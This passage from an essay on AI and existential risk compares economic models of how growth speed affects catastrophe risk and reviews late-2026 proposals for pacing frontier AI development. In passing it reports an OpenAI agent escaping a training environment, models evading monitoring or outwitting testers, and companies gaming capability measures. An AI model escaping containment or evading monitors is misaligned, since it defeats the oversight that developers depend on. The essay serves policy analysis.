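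The risk of each invention may also depend on how much people hurry. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power n. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^n but halves the time spent crossing a stage, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(n−1). Pure state risk has n = 0, so doubling the speed halves the total. Russian roulette has n = 1, so speed makes no difference. If n = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, perhaps because developers skip tests and have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

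Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk in this way, and call its effect on transition risk ambiguous. This exception matters a great deal for AI, because Ord and many others attribute most of the risk from AI to its development. Nobody has estimated n for AI or any other technology.

Speed can be just as harmful if safety measures do not speed up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor:

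hazard rate = A × 1/(1 + t)²

The safety factor shrinks over time on a fixed schedule that technology cannot change. Suppose technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time. If k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If technology grows faster, with k at 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

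If technology stops in this example (k = 0), cumulative risk is only 1 and the chance of survival rises to 37%. Stagnation, which guaranteed catastrophe in the basic model, is now better than growth because safety keeps improving even without growth.

The disagreement about speed depends largely on what makes people safer. Some protection comes from technology, such as better instruments that detect a new disease sooner. But negotiators need time to build trust between governments, and researchers need a year to see how an AI system behaves over a year. If most protection depends on time rather than on new technology, slowing down helps.

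### Buying safety with wealth

The basic model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that accelerating on this basis would mean acting on "blind hope". They also accept Thorstad's complaint that people had mostly asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, and they look to economics for one. As people grow richer, another holiday or a larger house adds less to their well-being, while their lives become more valuable to them, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

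In the model, the most that society could consume equals its level of technology, A. A planner chooses the share x that people actually consume and gives up the rest to reduce risk, for example by banning dangerous ways of producing goods or by paying for disease detection. The hazard rate is:

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much technology raises it, and β measures how much restraint lowers it. α is positive, and β is greater than both 1 and α.

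Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, their consumption doubles and so does the hazard rate. If they consume only half of what they could, their consumption stays the same and the hazard rate halves, since 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. If they consume 60%, their consumption rises by 20% and the hazard rate falls by 28%.

Societies mostly choose consumption when they are poor and increasingly choose safety as they get richer, so the hazard rate rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern economists have proposed for pollution, which grows as countries industrialise and shrinks once they can afford to clean up. If the benefit of extra consumption fades quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. This can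 happen even if the planner does not care about the distant future. Faster growth brings the safer period sooner, and expecting faster growth also makes the planner more careful now, because there is more to lose.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Aschenbrenner reached similar conclusions from a model in which danger grew with the production of consumer goods. Thorstad objected that the model had the wrong source of danger. It might suit climate change, since factories and cars emit carbon dioxide, but engineered diseases and misaligned AI come from new technology. If so, buying fewer goods would do little to reduce the risk, and society might have to restrain technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their new model withstands his criticism.

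Trammell and Aschenbrenner have answered half of Thorstad's objection. The hazard rate now rises directly with technology, as Thorstad wanted, but because β is greater than α, people can always outweigh the danger of new technology by giving up some of the extra consumption it makes possible. This is plausible for laboratory inspections or stocks of protective equipment, which a rich country can buy, but much less plausible for a superintelligent AI if nobody knows how to make one safe at any price. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the exponents to illustrate the mechanism and did not base them on measurements. If α were larger than β, even a society that gave up all its growth in consumption would become less safe as technology advanced.

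The model's planner also decides for everyone and responds at once, while real governments compete and can take years to pass a law. Aviation became safer as the world grew richer, which fits the theory, but airlines and regulators had thousands of crashes to learn from and passengers who could refuse to fly. By contrast, people who fear an engineered pandemic cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer laboratory.

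Trammell and Aschenbrenner have made their conclusion more cautious. They say in the abstract of their December 2025 revision that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Stagnation is therefore not the safest policy in most of their cases. But growth can still be too fast, so their conclusion is compatible with slowing one technology, or even all of them, from an unusually rapid pace.

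### How much danger growth is worth

Jones asks a different question. He assumes that people have to choose between growth and survival, and works out how much risk they should accept.

The answer in his Russian roulette model depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Suppose well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, and death counts as zero. Well-being is 6 today, rises to 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never reaches 7 however rich people become. Suppose also that this society is offered a series of inventions, each of which doubles consumption but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. It should accept the first three. The fourth would raise well-being from 6.875 to 6.9375, a gain of less than 1%, so the society should refuse it and stay where it is.

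In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones applied the same reasoning to AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose well-being is 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. Well-being then starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 a year without limit. Each year of using AI also brings an expected loss of 1% of well-being, so people should stop when well-being reaches 10 and that loss equals the yearly gain. This takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times today's level and people have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being is 7 − 1/c instead, it can never exceed 7, and they should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

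In both formulas, people value a year of life today at six times what they consume in that year. The formulas differ only in how much people who are already rich value additional wealth, yet the recommended period of AI use is about nine times as long under one as under the other. Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be weighing one risk of death against another.

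Jones's calculation assumes that life is safe once people stop using AI. In the abstract of their revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise much of the literature for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. If other technologies already carry risk and AI would help to reduce it, stopping would mean losing that reduction, which Jones leaves out. But he counts only the well-being of people alive at the time, and someone who also cared about future generations would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

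### Changing the order of inventions

All these models treat technology as a single quantity that people can speed up or slow down. In practice, people can often speed up one invention and delay another. In 2002 Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach now usually called differential development.

Suppose a method of making deadly viruses will arrive in ten years and a general defence against them in thirty, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% in each year between the two. The total risk is about 18%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the method arrives in five years and the defence in fifteen, so the gap shrinks to ten years and the risk to about 10%. If people instead bring only the defence forward by twenty years, or delay only the method by twenty, the gap and the risk disappear.

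Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about real diseases. Supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer pathogens may well reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology would. Their argument for acceleration assumes that all relevant technologies speed up together, so it doesn't support speeding up only the dangerous ones.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a version of this idea, which he called "d/acc" (defensive acceleration), in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wanted developers to favour technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease, secure software and tools that help readers check what they see online. He preferred this to a ban partly because no central authority would have to decide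 what everyone else may build. But in a follow-up in January 2025 he was willing to consider a worldwide reduction in computing power for a year or two, if milder measures were not enough to prevent disaster.

Differential development works only if people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Von Neumann, who doubted that bans could work, also doubted that people could make this distinction, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together. He was largely right about basic science. Learning how a virus enters human cells can help a biologist make a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. But products are often easier to sort this way than discoveries. Air filters and masks protect against almost any airborne disease and are nearly useless as weapons.

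AI is a harder case. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. This made the models better behaved but also much more useful, and OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Tools for monitoring AI systems or securing the computers they run on have less obvious commercial side effects. Developers can therefore still favour protection, but safety research is too broad a category to speed up without considering what else the work will make possible.

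### The pacing proposals of late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, senior figures at the two leading American AI companies were calling for limits on the speed of development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the risks would "grow from here" (Fortune, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

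In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

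They favoured perplexity as the measure, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as picking one of ten equally likely words. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

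On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own figures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for solving problems well.

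凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. A slowdown might then end with a sudden jump. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training,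 how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure is the closest to the loop Good described.

Amodei also set out a waiting period on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Amodei had earlier called for 60 days, and that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

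A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so its effect would grow as self-improvement sped up. If each generation took six months, a 14-day wait would add about 8%. If each took one week, the same wait would triple the generation time. The real delay would be smaller, because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model.

### What would justify slowing down

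Amodei's proposals depend on his view that developers can make transition risk very small by training, testing and monitoring their models carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, rushing a step raises its risk and taking more time lowers it. If the chance of disaster at each step were fixed, delaying the next step would not reduce it.

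In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough when the driver cannot see the edge, and he thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is more like slowing to 85. Even if six more generations followed once self-improvement took off, the waits would add only 84 days.

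The comparison fits a fixed delay, which ends whether or not anyone has learnt anything. A limit that no company may pass until people can monitor the models is more like stopping the car until the fog lifts. Altman and Brockman's proposal could therefore be much stricter than Amodei's waiting period, but only if companies agree on a limit, can measure it and obey it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that the same will be true of superintelligence. Managing weaker models safely is limited evidence about models that can outwit the people testing them.

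Slowing down also makes sense only if waiting is fairly safe. As a rough calculation, excluding Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI from his total of one in six leaves about 7% a century for everything else, or a little under 0.08% a year. If safe superintelligence would end all those other dangers at once, delaying it by a year would add less than 0.08 percentage points of risk, so the delay would reduce the overall risk if it lowered the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%. A ten-year delay would have to lower it to about 9.2%. These are small improvements for a year or a decade of safety work to achieve, although the calculation leaves out the harm that existing AI models could do in the meantime and the people whom faster medical progress would have saved.

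The case for slowing down also assumes that everyone slows down. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, had "a real competitive cost". If only the most careful company stops, it may lose its influence without delaying the technology.

The same problem arises between countries. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. His own preference is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international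 slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

If a year or two of extra safety work would be enough, the United States might be able to slow down for that long on its own. If Lifland is right about the time required, a slowdown within one country would end before the work was done, and only an agreement that included China could provide enough time.
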